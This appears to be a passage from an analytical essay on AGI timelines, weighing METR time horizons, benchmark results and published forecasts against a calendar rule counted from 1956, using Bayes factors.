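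Near-certainty that AGI will arrive within ten years requires evidence that can distinguish AGI nine years away from AGI fifteen years away. A forecaster might think the progress so far would be impossible if AGI were more than twenty years away, but equally likely whether it is under ten years away or ten to twenty. That forecaster would put the chance of AGI within ten years at 56%. To reach 90%, which takes a factor of 63, the forecaster would also have to think the progress at least seven times as likely if AGI is under ten years away as if it is ten to twenty.

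### Evidence that favours an early date

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of recent progress. In April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success was one that takes an expert 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April. The survey asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how long this horizon would be by the end of the year. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

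Among the same respondents, experts expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the 80% horizon grew as fast as the 50% horizon has, it would rise from three hours to eight by the spring of 2027 at the older pace of threefold a year, or by about October 2026 at the newer pace of tenfold. That is a short extrapolation from a single jump, close to the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. The miss is still informative, because the May figure should have surprised people who expected slower progress more than those who expected faster progress.

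The range of what AI can do has also widened. Bouchard had argued that a new approach to AI could not go from obscurity to AGI within seven years. In reply, Steven Byrnes asked how a forecaster in 2018 would have judged a description of AI in 2025. In 2018 the best systems could not pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds. By 2025 the best systems could pass doctoral qualifying exams across many fields and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes expected that the forecaster would have called this extremely unlikely. His example shows that AI can progress more in seven years than informed people think possible, which weakens any argument for a late date that relies on such fast progress seeming implausible.

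In 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Ord found the result impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. It is stronger evidence of progress than an exam score, because the answer could not have been in the training data.

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development could help most in choosing between an estimate of nine years and one of fifteen. If AI systems already do much of the work of improving their successors, the remaining steps could go quickly. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration supports this possibility, but it is a guess about one company. Ord doubts that the feedback will produce an explosion of progress, because writing code may not be what limits AI research. Researchers also have to choose experiments and think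 of new designs, and he had not seen AI do either well by July 2026.

### Evidence that counts for less than it seems to

We can't tell from any of these measures how close AI is to AGI. Ord points out that AI has repeatedly gone from failing a benchmark to saturating it, and that nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Even if METR's trend continued perfectly, we wouldn't know which time horizon corresponds to AGI. A result like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that AI has improved since the spring but much weaker evidence about how far it has left to go, because the same scores could appear in 2026 whether AGI arrives in 2033 or 2045.

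The fastest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and a model can practise on millions of problems. Most work can't be checked this way. Ord suggests that an AI system learning by trial and error to run a café at a profit might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Progress on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will manage the others, and any definition of AGI that covers nearly all intellectual work includes both kinds of task.

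Reliability is another weak point. Bouchard's definition of AGI requires a system to match people who do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, but METR's tests stop at 80%. In July 2026 Ord said he expected at least one blatant error an hour when talking to a leading model, along with other errors that a non-specialist would miss.

Bouchard also argued, in October 2025, that if AI could do people's jobs, it would already be replacing workers or making them more productive. One study found mixed results among customer support staff, and METR found that programmers were 19% slower with an AI assistant. Newer models have since surpassed the tools tested in both studies. Slow adoption is also weak evidence about AI's ability, because firms can take years to reorganize around a technology that works. It matters more for definitions of AGI that require the AI to be on sale at a reasonable price,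 such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

Another of Bouchard's arguments looks weaker now. Bouchard did not expect AI to improve quickly at "agentic" tasks, in which a system carries out a series of actions on a computer, because developers lacked large datasets of such tasks. But METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Anthropic's best model nearly tripled between January and February 2026, though with a wide margin of error. A defender of the argument could reply that METR's tasks are mostly in software, where automatic checking makes up for the missing data.

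Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Moving from the rule's 9% down to 0.1% takes evidence that is a hundred times as likely if AGI is more than seven years away than if it is closer. That is stronger evidence than the factor of 63 needed for 90% confidence in AGI within ten years, and mixed results from studies of office software are not that strong. Part of the gap between Bouchard's estimate and the rule's comes from Bouchard's strict definition of AGI, which requires AI to learn from as few examples as a person needs. A forecaster may reasonably think that this will take much longer than ordinary AGI. Most of the remaining confidence rests on the claim that large language models cannot become AGI however large they get.

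LeCun and Marcus make the same claim, and Bouchard adds that about three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. If they are right, the improvement of language models is nearly irrelevant to the date, since it would look the same whether the method that does work is five years away or fifty. A forecaster who is unsure can split the estimate. Let r be the probability that current methods lead to AGI, and suppose that in that case the evidence justifies a 90% chance within ten years. If they do not, the chance stays at 12.5%. Then

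P(AGI within 10 years) = r × 0.9 + (1 − r) × 0.125.

The chance is 32% when r is one quarter and 51% when r is one half. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, but the formula shows why Marcus and an enthusiast can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

The 12.5% may be too low even if LeCun is right. Byrnes argued that a new method would develop faster than language models did, because researchers now have far more computing power and better software. Another commenter replied that much of that software was built for the present approach, and that a different one would have its own bottlenecks. Bouchard countered that language models were still not AGI seven years after the first GPT, and that people who expect them to get there mostly allow another two to seven years. At that pace, a new method would take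 nine to fourteen years to go from its first demonstration to AGI.

### Adding up the evidence

Six results that are each twice as likely if AGI is near give a combined factor of 64, enough to raise the estimate to 90%, but only if each result would still be twice as likely after the forecaster had allowed for the others. Scores in mathematics, programming and puzzle-solving all rose after developers began training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. Once a forecaster has counted that advance, a further benchmark score adds little evidence.

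Forecasts can also repeat the same evidence. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, bases much of its work on METR's time horizons. It says its original model used them to estimate how much effective computing power an AI programmer would need. A forecaster who revises the estimate for METR's data and again for the group's early date has counted the data twice.

The factor also depends on how precisely the forecaster describes the progress. Six decades passed between 1956 and 2016 without AGI. Experts were excited in three of them, the first two during the field's early boom and the third during the boom in expert systems. If the evidence is only that experts are excited, the factor is therefore at most 2, even if excitement is certain in the last decade before AGI. A factor of 2 raises the chance from 12.5% to 22%. If the evidence is instead that one system can write software,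 pass professional exams and hold a conversation, it appeared in none of the six decades. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a one-in-eight chance of seeing it in a decade that does not end in AGI, so the factor could be as high as 8, which would raise the chance to 53%.

Too few decades have passed to justify a much larger factor than that. The narrower description also has the weakness that somebody wrote it after seeing what AI could do, just as a forecaster in 1985 could have written one to fit expert systems.

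### How current forecasts compare

Published forecasts show how much weight other people give this evidence. The calendar rule puts the odds of AGI within Z years at Z to 70. A forecast with a median Z years away puts them at even, so moving from the rule to the forecast means multiplying the odds by 70/Z.

The earliest forecasts come from people who model the process in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median of 2030 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI will transform the world during the present American presidential term, while the rule gives AGI under 3%. A few years ago his median for AI able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, but he later moved it back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines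 Update* (2026) then moved his date for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing METR's revised set of tasks as one reason. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later update moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put AGI fifty years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that by February 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By late July, the median was October 2032. 80,000 Hours criticizes the site's four-part definition of AGI as both too strict, because it includes general robotics, and too loose, because it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific insights.

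The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, though people often quote these dates without the condition. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the experts' overall median to the late 2050s.

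Multiplying the panel's median answers together is only approximate, but it allows a comparison with the rule at several dates.

| By | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Gott's rule from 1956 | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 2050 | 40% | 26% | 1.9 |
| 2065 | 60% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Before 2100 | 80% | 51% | 3.8 |

The experts' forecast for the next thirteen years is barely above what the age of the field alone would give. They differ from the rule mainly in thinking that AGI is unlikely to take until the twenty-second century. Their near-term forecast is low partly because the definition is strict and the panel has to agree that a system meets it, which could take years. The experts may also be too slow to react to progress, as their forecast for METR's horizon suggests. Over nine months they did raise their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, but the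 Forecasting Research Institute found a larger rise among the superforecasters.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers for the group AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forethought reports that the expected wait fell by about 30% between the two surveys. Individual answers varied widely, and the 80% intervals of the combined forecasts ran from years to centuries.

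| Forecast | What has to exist | Median | How the median has moved | Factor needed from Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Later since about 2023, with an earlier milestone brought forward in 2026 | 18 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 2033 | 37 years earlier since 2020, but two years later over the past year | 10 |
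| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | 2038 | | 6 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Earlier since 2023 | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Late 2050s | | 2 |
| Gott's rule | Any definition not yet met | 2096 | Two years later each year | 1 |

Between 2020 and 2026, Metaculus's median moved 37 years earlier, while the rule's moved twelve years later, from 2084 to 2096. Part of the Metaculus shift corrected forecasts that had been too late. But a median that moved 37 years in six years can move again, and over the latest year it moved later, which is a reason not to treat the present crowd estimate as settled. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots the changing medians of well-known researchers on a chart that ends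 in 2046. The chart includes only people who have published precise forecasts, so it probably leaves out many who think the question too uncertain to answer.

### Whether a trend should override the age

Caves wrote that "readily available current information is more cogent than prior information" for predicting the future. The calendar rule supports this. A further year without AGI lowers the ten-year chance only from 12.5% to 12.3%, while a single piece of evidence that doubles the odds raises it to 22%. After seventy years without AGI, one more year changes the estimate so little that almost any real news about AI matters more.

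Caves's own example shows how current information can mislead. In June 2008 he cited the Chicago Cubs' excellent record that season as a sign that their World Series drought might end soon. He was right that the Copernican median of 99 more years was a poor estimate, but the drought lasted until 2016.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that forecasters should either model what drives a trend or accept the Lindy default. Alexander's example is an epidemic, which a forecaster can predict from how fast the disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people are still susceptible. For AI, he thinks forecasters understand the cost of data centres fairly well, but not why larger models keep improving or whether they might suddenly stop.

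His demand and Caves's advice amount to much the same thing in Bayesian terms. Calculating a Bayes factor for a benchmark score means estimating how probable that score would be if AGI were near and if it were far off, which requires at least a rough model of how AI progresses. Without such a model, Caves's current information can't change the estimate. The disagreement is over what to do when the model is poor. Alexander would fall back on the age of the trend, which gives an early date, and a defender of the calendar rule would fall back on the age of the field, which gives a late one.

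One reason for caution is that earlier evidence also looked decisive to people with good models. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would take over all radiologists' jobs by 2021, but by late 2025 it had not. Many executives and engineers expected driverless cars to be everywhere years ago. Bouchard uses both cases to argue for scepticism about AGI. They show that an expert can be right that AI will get much better at a task, as Hinton was about reading scans, and wrong about how much of the job that task covers.

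This is a reason to use a smaller factor, but not to ignore the evidence. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a factor of 63, which raises the ten-year chance from the calendar rule's 12.5% to 90%. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the model is as wrong as Hinton's was, and that the evidence should then not move the estimate at all, the ten-year chance is the average of the two, or 51%. That is nearly forty points below the model's estimate but still four times the calendar rule's.

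### Why Ord's date is so much earlier than the rule's

Ord defends the Lindy estimate only as a starting point when little is known. A forecaster who has a life table based on millions of people should change the expected pattern of deaths very little after learning that one more person has survived to a given age. Nobody has a life table for AGI, but forecasters do know about computing power, research methods and what current systems can do.

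His own forecast is for what he calls transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. In Forethought's essay, he gives a median of 2038, an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and about a one-in-five chance within five years. His forecast is wide because informed people with different kinds of knowledge have disagreed for years, and a narrow one would leave very little chance that those who disagree with him are closer to the truth. He also notes that individual experts give wide ranges. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

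Ord therefore abandons the rule's date but keeps a distribution of roughly the same shape. Gott's rule, applied to something twelve years old, gives a median of twelve more years and an 80% interval from about 16 months to 108 years. Ord's upper limit is nearly the same, although he did not derive it from the rule. His forecast differs mainly in the near term, where he gives a 20% chance of AGI within five years and the rule, applied to the same twelve years, gives 29%. The rule always makes the next year the most likely one for AGI to arrive, and Ord's forecast does not.

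His figures imply an average chance of about 4% a year for the first five years, 7% a year from then until 2038, and under 2% a year over the rest of the century. He has said the chance might fall because companies cannot keep raising their spending at the present rate and the supply of human writing to train on is limited. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, he thinks that may be a sign that AGI needs new ideas. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, his forecast puts the yearly chance from then on not far from the 1.4% that the calendar rule gives for 2027.
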